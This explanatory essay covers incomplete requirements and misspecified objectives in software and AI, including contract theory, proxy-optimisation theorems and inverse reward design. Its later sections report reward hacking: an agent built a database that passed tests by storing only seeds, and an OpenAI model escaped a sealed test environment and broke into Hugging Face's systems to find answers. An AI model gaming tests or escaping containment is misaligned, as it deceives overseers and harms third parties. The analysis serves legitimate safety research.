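The bank's customer discovered such a condition when she tried the prototype. Suppose she liked paying her landlord with one tap, but then paid a plumber for the first time, and the money left just as fast for an account number she had copied from a text message. The two versions of her request are:

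- What she said: if I am logged in, skip the second check.
- What she would accept: if I am logged in and the payee is a registered contact, skip the second check.

The two rules differ only for payments to new payees, which may be rare. If 2% of her payments go to someone new, a trial of 20 ordinary payments has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of including none, in which case she would finish it satisfied with the wrong rule. She would need about 149 ordinary payments for a 95% chance of at least one new payee. An analyst who asks her to pay someone new needs only one payment, but must already suspect that the payee matters.

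*Desiree* (Li, 2016) lists incompleteness separately from ambiguity, vagueness and inconsistency. An ambiguous statement has more than one definite meaning. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) retells a case from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson about a computer-controlled chemical reactor. The requirement was "If a fault occurs, leave all controlled variables as they were." The engineers used "controlled variables" to mean the temperature and pressure, but the programmers took it to mean software values such as a valve setting. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the valve to add more catalyst. The program left the valve open, and the reactor overheated.

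The customer's request is clear, precise and consistent with everything else she said, so nothing in it shows that a condition is missing. By contrast, an analyst can find vagueness and conflict by examining the words. The request would have been vague if she had asked to skip the check for "small" payments, because nobody could say whether £80 qualified. It would have conflicted with a demand for a second check on every payment, because no system could satisfy both.

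### Why conditions go missing

People omit conditions for different reasons, and what brings a condition to light depends on the reason. The examples below are invented.

| Reason for the omission | Example | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Too obvious to mention | One tap must not send the money twice | A naive question from an outsider |
| Hard to put into words | She can tell when a payment request looks wrong, but not how she knows | Watching her sort real requests |
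| Never considered | New payees need a check | A prototype, or an incident |
| Too costly to write down | What to do if her contact's bank merges with another during a transfer | The event itself |

Facts that are obvious to a speaker may not be obvious to the listener. Shaw once needed alcohol fuel for a camping stove in Finland and knew the Finnish name and the brands, but took a day and a half to learn that only staffed petrol stations sold it. A Finn giving directions might not have thought to mention this. Shaw adds that some values can be so deeply embedded in a client's culture that the client is unaware of holding them. Asking such a client for a complete list of conditions will not reveal those values.

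Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but can't easily state. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's summary that "we can know more than we can tell." Shaw saw an example at a chemical plant that had just moved its monitoring into a central control room. The company gained less control than it had expected, because experienced operators had been anticipating trouble from smells and changes in sound as they walked around the plant. A list of the readings they consulted would have left out these cues.

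Other tacit knowledge belongs to a group. The sociologist Harry Collins calls it collective tacit knowledge, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's activities. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

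A condition that nobody has considered may become apparent only when someone violates it. Shaw describes a component that measured wafers in a semiconductor factory and collected some data only for its own use. When its developer changed that data, users of other systems complained because they had come to rely on it. They had probably never thought to ask that the data stay the same.

### A list with no natural end

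The customer's request would still be incomplete with "registered contacts only" added. A thief holding her unlocked phone could register himself as a contact. A fraudster could pose as her landlord and send her new account details. She might also want a check on a payment ten times the usual size, unless it is a flat deposit due within the hour.

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, named this the qualification problem in the late 1970s. One of his examples was crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat must not leak, and it needs unbroken oars that fit the rowlocks. Someone can always think of another condition, so a reasoner that had to confirm every one would never start crossing.

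McCarthy's response was to reason by default. In simplified form, the rule becomes:

boat(x) and not abnormal(x) → x can cross the river

The reasoner assumes that nothing is abnormal unless its facts imply otherwise, and withdraws the conclusion if it learns of a broken oar. This keeps the rule short, but the reasoner still has to know that a broken oar counts as abnormal and a scratched one does not. A bank that tried to fix an incomplete requirement by writing "skip the check unless the payment is abnormal" would face the same difficulty, because that wording leaves "abnormal" undefined.

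McCarthy was concerned with the conditions for an action to succeed, which in Zave and Jackson's terms belong in K, the domain assumptions. The customer's missing conditions belong in R, the requirements, because they concern whether she wants the action to succeed. For example, a transfer can work perfectly and still send her money to a thief. An analyst therefore has two open-ended lists of conditions to consider, and checking that the payment system works helps only with K.

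Longer lists of exceptions also make the feature less useful to the customer, who asked for it so that she could avoid checks. Each exception brings back a check in some situation, and with enough exceptions she would again have the system she complained about.

### How people manage with incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem in agreements between people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply their work to AI. The ideal is a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes what one party receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give several reasons why real contracts fall short:

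- The parties do not think of every circumstance that matters.
- Working out and drafting further terms costs too much.
- Some terms are expensive to enforce, and complicated ones lead to more disputes and more mistakes by courts.
- Some circumstances are impossible to describe unambiguously, or to prove to a court.
- The parties expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate.
- They expect a judge or other third party, who will have better information, to fill the gaps.
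- One party keeps quiet because raising the matter would reveal something, or both leave out a term for strategic reasons.

Most of these have a counterpart in the design of AI systems. Designers fail to foresee situations, decide that covering more of them isn't worth the work, and want some rewards that nobody knows how to implement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". (The next section covers the harm this can do when a system optimises such a reward.)

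Leaving a condition out can be sensible. Suppose the bank could specify 500 unusual situations at a cost of 10 units each (the numbers are invented). Each situation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising and would cost 2,000 units if it did, so the expected loss from leaving it out is 2 units. That is less than the cost of specifying it, so the bank should specify none of them. But if the situations are independent, the chance that at least one will arise is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. A missing condition that causes trouble therefore doesn't prove that the analyst was careless.

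Gaps left on purpose are also different from oversights. If the bank doesn't know how large a one-tap payment customers will tolerate, it can agree with its supplier to set the limit after a three-month trial. Writing a guess into the contract now would make the contract look more complete but might make it worse.

People can live with incomplete contracts because a contract isn't the only source of their obligations. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties presumably don't intend the seller to deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas. Lawyers call such unwritten conditions implied terms. Some come from courts, and others from custom and shared norms.

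Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. If someone later puts a vase in its path, a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. A human worker on an equivalent contract will walk around it, even though nobody mentioned vases when hiring her. She knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or reputation, or feel ashamed. She can also rely on limits to what her employer may claim was implied. For example, nobody would expect her to finish the job if the employer locked her out.

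A permanent rule against breaking vases would not give the robot the worker's ability to judge when breaking one is acceptable. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, the worker should perhaps knock the vase over. If the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery, perhaps she shouldn't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider writing a community's norms into a machine as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They want machines that can predict which actions a community would condemn in a particular situation and count that condemnation against those actions.

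Shared norms are most useful to an analyst for conditions almost everyone would insist on, such as not taking a payment twice. The bank can't infer from them whether this customer wants one-tap payments to new payees, because reasonable customers differ about that and no community would condemn either choice. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield distinguish learning a community's norms from learning a person's preferences.

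### Whether AI systems share the background

The text that language models learn from contains many of the norms that people leave out of contracts. In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) apply the theory of incomplete contracts to these models. They argue that models need normative competence, the ability to judge what is appropriate in a given context. For example, a model that suggests an evening in a bar to someone living where alcohol is forbidden has followed the request but missed an unstated condition. They are proposing research, and they expect some uncertainty to remain whatever developers do. They suggest treating the gaps in what people specify as an opportunity to involve more of those a system affects.

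Shaw is more sceptical, arguing that a model can use only what leaves a trace in its training data. People have documented sunflowers as a source of oil, a national symbol of Ukraine and a favourite subject of Van Gogh, but they have not documented most of the private associations that might explain why a particular client wants sunflowers on a website. Shaw also reports that several papers at a 2026 software architecture conference used AI to analyse existing code. The AI mostly recovered the modules and their dependencies, but mostly failed to recover the abstractions behind them. According to Shaw, Ford lost critical knowledge when it tried to replace people with AI and is now trying to rehire senior engineers.

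This argument is strong for knowledge that leaves no record, such as how a failing pump smells. It is weaker when records show people's choices but not their reasons. A bank's logs might show that a customer always rereads the account number before paying someone new, even if she has never mentioned it. A model trained on many such choices could learn to predict where she would want a check. Spangher and colleagues tested whether models can learn more from recorded choices than from stated criteria, but they used texts rather than software requirements.

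### What practitioners report

The largest survey evidence on missing requirements comes from an international project called Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering (NaPiRE). A 2016 paper of the same name, by Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, reports answers from 228 companies in ten countries, collected in 2014 and 2015. One representative of each company or business unit chose the five most critical problems from a list of 21.

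Respondents chose "Incomplete and/or hidden requirements" most often, at 48%. If they had each chosen five problems at random, each problem would have received about 24%. Poor communication with the customer received 41%, changing goals or requirements 33%, overly abstract requirements 33% and inconsistent requirements 19%. Incomplete or hidden requirements were also among the three most cited problems in every combination of company size and development method that the researchers examined, although one of these groups had only four companies. Agile development did not remove the problem, which 18 of 30 small agile companies chose.

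Of the 109 respondents who chose missing requirements as a problem, 43 (39%) said it had caused a project to fail. Fewer respondents chose changing goals and requirements, but 51% of those who did said it had caused a failure. Respondents most often attributed missing requirements to analysts who lacked training or experience, and the effects they mentioned included overruns, rework and poor quality.

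These are opinions about projects, and nobody counted the missing conditions. Respondents may also have blamed analysts for conditions that no stakeholder could have stated. The companies took part by invitation, and almost a third were in Brazil. There is little newer evidence. *Req-Space*, a November 2026 study of tools for reviewing requirements, still cites the 228 companies and points out that such surveys don't measure whether reviews work. *ImReq* (2026) evaluated another such tool with ten practitioners, mainly from small and medium-sized companies in Thailand. All ten reported problems with ambiguous requirements, nine reported problems with incomplete ones, and none used a formal checklist, standard or tool for reviews.

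### How much stated criteria leave out

Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much of a preference people can put into words. They gathered 317 million judgments that people had already made about 2.8 million texts, including votes on jokes, magazine editors' picks, acceptances of academic papers and decisions to merge code. From these they built 42 prediction tasks in seven fields. For each task, they trained three kinds of model to predict which texts people preferred:

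- V receives only the results of programs that check the text, such as whether a code change breaks a test that used to pass.
- VA also receives scores from a language model that judges the text against written criteria, such as whether a message explains what changed and why.
- VAT can also learn directly from the full text and people's choices.

The researchers scored each model by the probability that it ranks a preferred text above one that people did not prefer. Guessing scores 0.5, so the share of predictable preference that stated criteria account for is:

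share = (score of VA − 0.5) / (score of VAT − 0.5)

For votes on short stories on Reddit, VA scored 0.665 and VAT scored 0.792. VA's margin above 0.5 is therefore 0.165/0.292, or about 57%, of VAT's. Spangher and colleagues call the remaining 43% the articulability gap.

The gap could simply mean that nobody had found the right criteria. Spangher and colleagues therefore used four automated methods to search for criteria, refined the wording of each one, and estimated what further searching would add. If the last round of searching improved the score by G, and a proportion μ of the criteria it proposed were new, their estimate of what remains is:

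G × μ / (1 − μ)

This is the total if each further round adds μ times as much as the one before. For the stories, going from 8 to 144 criteria raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, with an estimated ceiling of 0.668.

VAT could also have an unfair advantage if it learned from clues unrelated to quality, such as when someone posted a story. Removing such clues lowered its score on the story task towards an estimated floor of 0.73. The gap between that floor and the ceiling of 0.668 is about half the original gap in score.

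The shares differ by field:

| Field | Share that stated criteria account for |
|---|---|
| Software, mathematics, journalism, law | At least 85% |
| Humour | About 85% for votes on jokes |
| Creative writing, academic peer review | 61% to 66% |

Individual tasks vary more, with gaps of up to 28% in software and 26% in mathematics. Programs alone accounted for 13% to 80% of predictable preference. In mathematics, automatic correctness checks barely predicted which answer a questioner would accept, scoring 0.55 at most, while written criteria, such as whether the argument was clear and brief, scored about 0.65. A requirements document limited to what a program can test would have left out most of what made an answer acceptable.

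The result for humour is surprising, and may be partly due to what counts as a stated criterion. One of the strongest criteria for jokes was "virality/shareability", which is close to asking the language model whether people will like the joke. Naming a quality is easier than specifying it. For example, "payments should feel safe" is also a stated criterion, but a programmer could not build from it.

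Gaps tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgment, which fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have measured tacit knowledge. They ruled out several other explanations, including weak language-model judges and poor ways of combining the criteria, but this doesn't establish what the remaining gap consists of. No field expert wrote criteria for the study, and an expert might have stated something the automated search missed. Some of the recorded choices are also poor evidence of preference. Citations, for example, partly measure attention.

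The results do not apply directly to requirements. The method measures shared preferences and treats one person's idiosyncrasies as noise, but an analyst may need to know them. It also concerns qualities that are hard to state, such as originality or good rhythm. A condition like "registered contacts only" is easy to state but may be left out because no one thought of it, so a small articulability gap would not show that a customer's request was complete.

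### Better elicitation

If inexperienced analysts cause many of the omissions, as the NaPiRE respondents believed, better questions should reduce them. Some developers already ask language models such questions. One developer interviewed for *LLMs' Reshaping of People, Processes, Products, and Society in Software Development* (2025) described giving ChatGPT an idea and asking what was missing.

In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026) asked 26 software engineering students and professionals in Germany to write five requirements each for a new application for writing and testing code. Each requirement named a user, a goal and a benefit. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, then rewrote all 130 using information about each person's age, gender, education and experience. Participants compared the new versions with their own.

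Participants typically rated the model's revisions "better" for readability, clear reasoning, lack of ambiguity and fit with what they had intended. They said that 43% of the revisions added something important they had not stated, 35% helped them understand their own requirement, and only 5% introduced an error.

The errors may be more common than that. The ten more experienced participants found six errors in their 50 revisions, or 12%, while the 16 less experienced ones found only one in their 80. The model may have made more mistakes for the experienced group, but Mircea and colleagues suggest that experienced people are better at noticing them. If so, less experienced stakeholders, who most need the model's help, are also less able to check its work.

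The ratings show that people liked the revisions and recognised many of the additions as things they wanted. This is useful evidence because recognising a condition is often easier than recalling it. But the ratings can't show that anyone had the additions in mind beforehand. In the choice-blindness experiments, people gave confident reasons for choices they had never made, and a participant might similarly adopt a plausible detail because it appeared in a polished version of her own sentence. Participants also knew that an AI system had written the revisions. Researchers could test whether participants adopt details in this way by inserting some that contradict what they had said earlier and counting how many they accept.

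The study had no revisions by human analysts for comparison. Mircea and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Hymel and Johnson, in which GPT-4 and a human expert each wrote requirements for 50 project ideas. The people who had submitted the ideas thought GPT-4's requirements matched their intentions better than the expert's and were about as complete. These ratings don't show how many conditions both versions left out, because participants could only judge the requirements they were shown. Programming environments are also a familiar kind of software, and a model has much less to draw on when the product is new.

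An analyst can at least estimate when further questions will stop being useful, with the formula that Spangher and colleagues used. Suppose the bank's latest round of interviews produced 20 conditions, four of them new, and adding those four cut complaints in a trial by 8 percentage points. The share of new conditions, μ, is 0.2, so further rounds should cut complaints by about 8 × 0.2/0.8, or 2 points. The estimate assumes that people tend to mention the most valuable conditions first, and Spangher and colleagues allow separately for rare, high-value criteria. The customer's condition about new payees could easily be one of these, since it affects few payments but could protect her savings. Asking her how a thief would use the app is more likely to reveal it than another round of the same interviews.

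## What happens when an incomplete objective is optimised

People who build from an incomplete specification usually fill in some of what is missing. An engineer told to let logged-in customers pay without a second check would probably ask about new payees, and would make sure that one tap didn't send the money twice. Software that searches for the highest score on a written objective will do these things only if they raise the score.

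*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes a mild case. The researchers had AI agents build data stores from short specifications, one of which set a memory budget of 8 GB. The first workable system used all 8 GB while idle, then ran out of memory within 30 seconds of testing. The specification didn't require spare memory, because its author assumed that any reasonable design would leave some. Once the researchers added a field for headroom, the same agent left about 15% free.

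That omission was easy to find because the system crashed. An omission is harder to find when exploiting it makes the system look better.

### Proxy objectives

What people care about is often hard to measure, so designers usually build a reward function around a proxy objective, which is measurable and tends to go along with it. Examples in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* include test scores for education and step counts for health. A university department that rewards publications may get more good research at first, but later get many variations on the same paper.

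Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot rewarded for the amount of dust it collects, which may dump dirt on the floor and sweep it up again. This can happen whenever a search finds the trick and the reward function gives it a high score, even without deception or malice.

### What happens to attributes left off the list

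Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out conditions under which maximising an incomplete objective must end badly. Their model has four parts:

- People value L attributes of the world, and more of each is better.
- Resources are limited. A cost function C rises with every attribute, and only states with C ≤ 0 are affordable. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level.
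- The proxy depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and rises with each of those.
- The machine keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can get, or grows without limit.

By the first theorem, if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible level. If one of them were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so the state would not be final.

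A human builder who forgets an attribute may simply neglect it. A maximiser treats it as a supply of resources for everything else.

The first theorem doesn't prove harm, because the lowest possible level might be tolerable. The second gives a condition for harm: for every level of true value u, however low, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact, which here means that it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. Loosely, anyone who pushes the world far enough in any direction reaches a state that is infeasible or worth less than u. If the condition holds and an unlisted attribute can fall far enough, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually brings true value down to u or lower, whatever u is. If the condition fails, a machine can maximise some incomplete proxy while true value keeps returning to a fixed level.

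The proof of the first half starts with the set of feasible states worth at least u. One of these states has the highest proxy score in the set, since a continuous function always reaches a maximum on a compact set. From that state, the machine can again lower an unlisted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a listed one, which increases the score. The highest attainable score therefore lies outside the set, so a machine whose score gets close enough to it must be in a state worth less than u.

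### A budget of 100

Suppose the bank has 100 units of effort to divide between the speed of payments, x, and their safety, y. Customers value the result at ln x + ln y, so doubling either one always adds the same value. The written objective is x alone. The bank starts with 40 of the 100 units unspent.

| Speed (the proxy) | Safety | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 6.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
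| 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | about 0 |

At first the proxy works well, because the extra speed comes out of the unspent effort. After the even split, all further speed comes out of safety. Going from 50 to 99 costs customers 3.2 units of value, and the next 0.99 costs another 4.6. As safety approaches zero, true value falls without limit, although the proxy can never pass 100. (The original model lets attributes go below zero, which a logarithm doesn't, but the reasoning is the same.)

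The final gains in proxy score do the most damage here. A weak optimiser that stopped at 90 would leave customers with 6.8, still more than they started with.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a sufficient condition for compactness that this example meets. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra value it yields per extra unit of resources, which is 1/x for speed and 1/y for safety. As an attribute grows, its sensitivity must never rise and must shrink towards zero. Value and resource use must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and each extra unit of an attribute must use at least some fixed positive amount of resources. The sensitivity requirement is a version of diminishing returns, which is common.

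"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates this with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the proxy objective. In the simulation, true value rose, levelled off and then fell quickly. It ended below its starting point whichever two attributes the proxy contained.

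### What the result depends on

The argument for harm depends on the proviso that an unlisted attribute can fall far enough. Suppose a regulation that nobody mentioned to the machine keeps safety at 10 or more. The machine then stops at 90 units of speed and 10 of safety, which is worth 6.8, so customers gain overall even though the objective is badly incomplete. Neth uses a similar example to argue that compactness doesn't guarantee harm.

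Neth also finds the condition too strict because it excludes any true value function with a limit on how bad things can get. If we compressed the bank's values into a scale from 0 to 1, compactness would fail, but the machine would still spend everything on speed and customers would still be worse off. The theorem therefore doesn't cover every case in which a proxy goes wrong.

Some omissions are harmless. If true value is x + 2y, and a unit of either attribute takes the same resources, the best plan is to put everything into y, so a proxy that measures only y leads to the same plan. An omission does harm when the best plan would give some resources to the missing attribute, as it would to safety in the bank's case. The theorems also concern the long run and don't give a rate, so a real project might end long before the damage began.

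Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the objective never changes and that the machine may alter anything. They then relax each assumption. If the machine leaves every unlisted attribute unchanged, and the proxy values the listed ones correctly, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But it is hard to prevent side effects on a large set of things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, people can replace the proxy at short intervals, each time listing the attributes most worth improving then. This works in the model if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. At the bank, it would mean rewarding speed only until it reached 50.

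### When every attribute is on the list

Adding the missing attributes to an objective doesn't remove the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies proxies that include every attribute people value and rise with each one, but trade them off at the wrong rates. The frontier is the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. If the attributes are bounded, optimising such a proxy can lead to an outcome worth η or less exactly when some state on the frontier is worth η or less.

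Their example is an AI agent that runs a restaurant's budget. It has accurate data on the number of meals served and on customer satisfaction, and its objective rises with both. Some objectives that fit this description are highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody.

The bank's budget shows roughly how wrong the rates have to be to produce a poor result. The proxy 99 ln x + ln y includes both attributes, but its maximum is at 99 units of speed and 1 of safety, the same poor result as in the third row of the table. The proxy 2 ln x + ln y has its maximum at about 67 units of speed and 33 of safety, which is worth 7.7 instead of 7.8, a difference customers would hardly notice.

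Cross and colleagues also consider a railway junction with two trains and four possible settings of the switches. People score the settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last is a crash. An agent could match the first three scores exactly and give the crash a 1. It would score three of the four settings correctly and still choose the crash, because a maximiser chooses whatever has the highest score, even when that score is a mistake.

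They acknowledge that they have proved only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Some of the proxies they construct are quite unnatural. The probability that training produces such a proxy depends on which errors training tends to make, and their model doesn't include that.

### Passing every test without storing the data

Krentsel and colleagues apply similar reasoning to software that AI agents write. An agent revises a program P until an evaluator E, such as a set of tests, accepts it:

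E(P, R, M) = pass

R is the recorded requirements, and M is a model of the environment in which the evaluator expects the program to run. M corresponds roughly to Zave and Jackson's domain assumptions, K. The stakeholders' intent, I, and the real world, W, are outside this loop. The requirement gap is the difference between R and I, and the model gap is the difference between M and W.

A third gap opens when the evaluator accepts a program that breaks a recorded requirement under conditions the model does cover. A formal proof can close this gap but not the other two.

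Their main example comes from experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which an agent built a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. After about 12 rounds without progress, the store suddenly became around six times faster. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that was supposed to look up values.

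The benchmark had generated each test value from its key and a small seed. The agent's program kept only the seed, 16 bytes per key, and recalculated the value whenever a test requested it. Every answer was correct, so the program passed. One of the specifications Liu and colleagues published has 250 million values of 100 bytes each and 8 GB of memory. The values would fill 25 GB, but the seeds would need only 4 GB, so such a store could run entirely in fast memory, though it would be useless for any data the benchmark had not generated.

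Both gaps were present. Krentsel and colleagues admit they never thought to write down the requirement that the store must keep whatever values its clients supply. The model assumed predictable values, but real ones are arbitrary. Unpredictable test values would have prevented this particular trick, but the requirement would still have been missing.

Another shortcut from the same project is harder to classify. On one workload, the agent dropped the usual method of spreading keys across memory and used each key directly as an address. This was fast because the keys happened to be closely packed whole numbers. With names or random identifiers as keys, the store would have silently returned wrong answers. Liu and colleagues treat the shortcut as a hack, but add that if the owner really does use closely packed numbers, the specification should include this, and the shortcut becomes a legitimate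 optimisation. Whether the code is a fault or an improvement therefore depends on the owner's intention, which the tests don't record.

The consequences can be much worse than a useless database. In July 2026, an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test exploited an unknown flaw in its sealed environment and reached the internet. It then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. According to Krentsel and colleagues, the task rewarded finding solutions but didn't state that the model had to work them out inside the test environment. The evaluators had also wrongly assumed that the environment was isolated.

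As with the requirement gap, nobody can generally certify that the model gap is closed, but the main reason is different. A claim that M leaves out nothing important is about what lies outside M, so reasoning within M can't establish it. Adding detail only produces a larger model, which may also leave out something important. Testing in the real world helps, but some conditions, such as large outages and security breaches, are too rare, costly or dangerous to test. The world also changes after the test, sometimes because people have started using the program.

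The exception is a task with strict bounds. If all anyone wants from an 8-bit adder is the right sum (modulo 256), a proof can cover all 65,536 pairs of inputs. Both gaps are then closed for the sum, but not for the adder's speed, power use or behaviour when hot.

After finding these hacks, Liu and colleagues added an auditing agent that looks for suspicious shortcuts and writes new tests to block them. The resulting stores passed every test, including the new ones, and beat the best existing system on all 18 specifications, by up to 4.6 times. Optimising an incomplete specification can evidently produce real gains if somebody keeps repairing it, but passing a growing list of tests doesn't prove that no hack remains.

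### Reading the written reward as evidence

The main technical response changes how the machine interprets its objective. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the machine treat a reward function, which the designer wrote with particular situations in mind, as evidence of what the designer wants. An analyst does much the same when treating a customer's request as evidence of what the customer intends.

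Let w be the intended reward, w′ the written one, and T the situations the designer had in mind. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in those situations:

P(w′ | w, T) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average value, according to the intended reward, of what the machine would do in T if it maximised the written one. The number β represents the designer's skill. At zero, designers write rewards at random, and at high values they nearly always write the best one available. Bayes' rule then turns this around:

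P(w | w′, T) ∝ P(w′ | w, T) × P(w)

If two possible intentions imply the same judgement of everything the machine might do in T, the written reward is no evidence for one over the other, so the machine should stay unsure which one the designer meant.

Suppose the bank's designer considered only payments to people on the customer's contact list. The designer could write either "reward skipping the check" or "reward making the check", and wrote the first. The table shows the value of each of the machine's options under the three possibilities for what the customer wants.

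| What she wants | Known payee: skip / check | New payee: skip / check |
|---|---|---|
| A: no checks | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| B: checks on new payees only | 1 / 0 | −100 / 0 |
| C: checks on every payment | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |

With β at 2, the designer would write "reward skipping the check" with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%, under A or B, and 12% under C. If all three were equally likely beforehand, A and B are now 47% likely each, and C is 6% likely.

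For a known payee, skipping the check has an average value of 0.94 and checking has an average value of 0.06, so the machine skips the check. For a new payee, skipping averages about −46, so the machine checks. It therefore follows the contact-list condition, although nobody wrote that condition down. A machine that optimised the written reward literally would have skipped the check in both cases.

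Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid world with dirt, grass, a target to reach and, in some maps, lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map included 5% lava. They measured how often a robot drove into lava that its reward function did not cover. Their robot sampled likely intentions and planned for the worst case among them, which is more cautious than planning for their average.

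In one version, the lava weight in the reward was arbitrary, because it had made no difference in training. In another, two sensors that had always agreed gave conflicting readings over lava, and one of them reported the target. The robot reliably avoided the lava in these simple cases, while a literal robot often entered it. In harder versions, the robot had no lava sensor and saw each square only as 50 numbers. It still did better than the literal robot, but both did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that knew only the three familiar terrains and could label lava as the target.

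The experimenters chose the written rewards themselves, some at random, so the tests don't show how well the method handles mistakes that human designers make.

### What the method still has to assume

The bank's machine could find the contact-list condition only because B was among its candidates. If B's probability had been below about 1%, the machine would have skipped the check on new payees too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that the method won't work well unless the candidates include the intended reward or something close to it. They used rewards that are weighted sums of features, which may be unable to express what someone wants. Inverse reward design therefore helps with a condition the designer forgot, as long as the machine can represent it.

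The machine also needs information about which situations the designer had in mind. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), lists other things the method treats as known, including the full range of rewards the designer could have written and how the machine turns a reward into behaviour. The formula also relies on an assumption about how designers make mistakes, which resembles the assumption about human planning that Armstrong and Mindermann showed a machine can't learn from observation. If designers share a systematic bias, such as overvaluing whatever is easy to measure, the inferred reward will reflect it.

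A robot that plans for the worst case will avoid unfamiliar lava, but it will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. At the bank, caution adds one extra check, but elsewhere it could remove most of the benefit of having the machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the machine would need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much a designer would have to communicate if the objective were fixed in advance. They consider objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the machine brings them about. For a very capable machine, they prove a lower limit of the form

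bits needed ≥ D / p

Here D grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, and p is the machine's best chance of achieving any particular outcome. Dividing by p matters because most safe outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to supply many alternatives. For an agent that maintains a company's software, the paper suggests that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

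The basic proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is very pessimistic, since a customer who objects to one theft will object to the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the limit would stay high, at least if the outcomes in a group tend to be attainable or unattainable together. They leave to later work the question of how far people's values generalise beyond such groups.

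The limit would apply to inverse reward design if the machine maximised its best guess about the intended reward, because inference can't add information that the designer never supplied about what they want. The limit doesn't directly cover a machine that plans for the worst case or keeps asking questions.

Marklund and colleagues note that most known reward hacking has been benign and that designers can usually patch a particular fault once they find it. They also prove that, under mild conditions, even a little information about what people want can produce a useful objective if the machine optimises it gently enough. They model gentle optimisation by penalising the machine for moving too far from a harmless default. Developers do something similar when they stop training early or keep a model close to an earlier version. However, this restraint also prevents the machine from doing some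 of the good it could have done.

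## Ratings, written principles and instructions for AI systems

Developers of language models collect people's ratings of a model's answers, write principles for how it should behave, and rely on users' instructions for the details of each task. They rarely write a reward function by hand. The ratings, principles and instructions are all evidence of what people want, and they share some of the problems of a requirements interview.

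### Six targets for alignment

Before choosing a method, a developer has to decide which of a person's wants the system should serve. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets. The table applies them, using invented examples, to an AI agent that handles payments for the bank's customer.

| Target | The agent does what... | Example |
|---|---|---|
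| Instructions | she tells it to do | It skips the second check every time, as she asked |
| Expressed intentions | she intends it to do | It skips the check, but never sends a payment twice |
| Revealed preferences | her behaviour shows she prefers | It stops asking about large payments, because she always approves them |
| Informed preferences | she would want if she were rational and informed | It restores the check when fraud spreads, before she has heard about it |
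| Interests | is objectively best for her | It blocks her gambling payments |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as she or society defines this | It refuses to help her empty her mother's account |

Researchers largely agree that agents shouldn't follow instructions to the letter. King Midas got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. In Gabriel's modern example, an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles, scoring highly but never finishing the race.

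Gabriel defines the target "expressed intentions" as what the person intends, which is an intentional state, so the label is slightly misleading in suggesting a stated intention. An agent can read the customer's words but has to infer what she meant, so Jureta's premise applies to this target and not to instructions.

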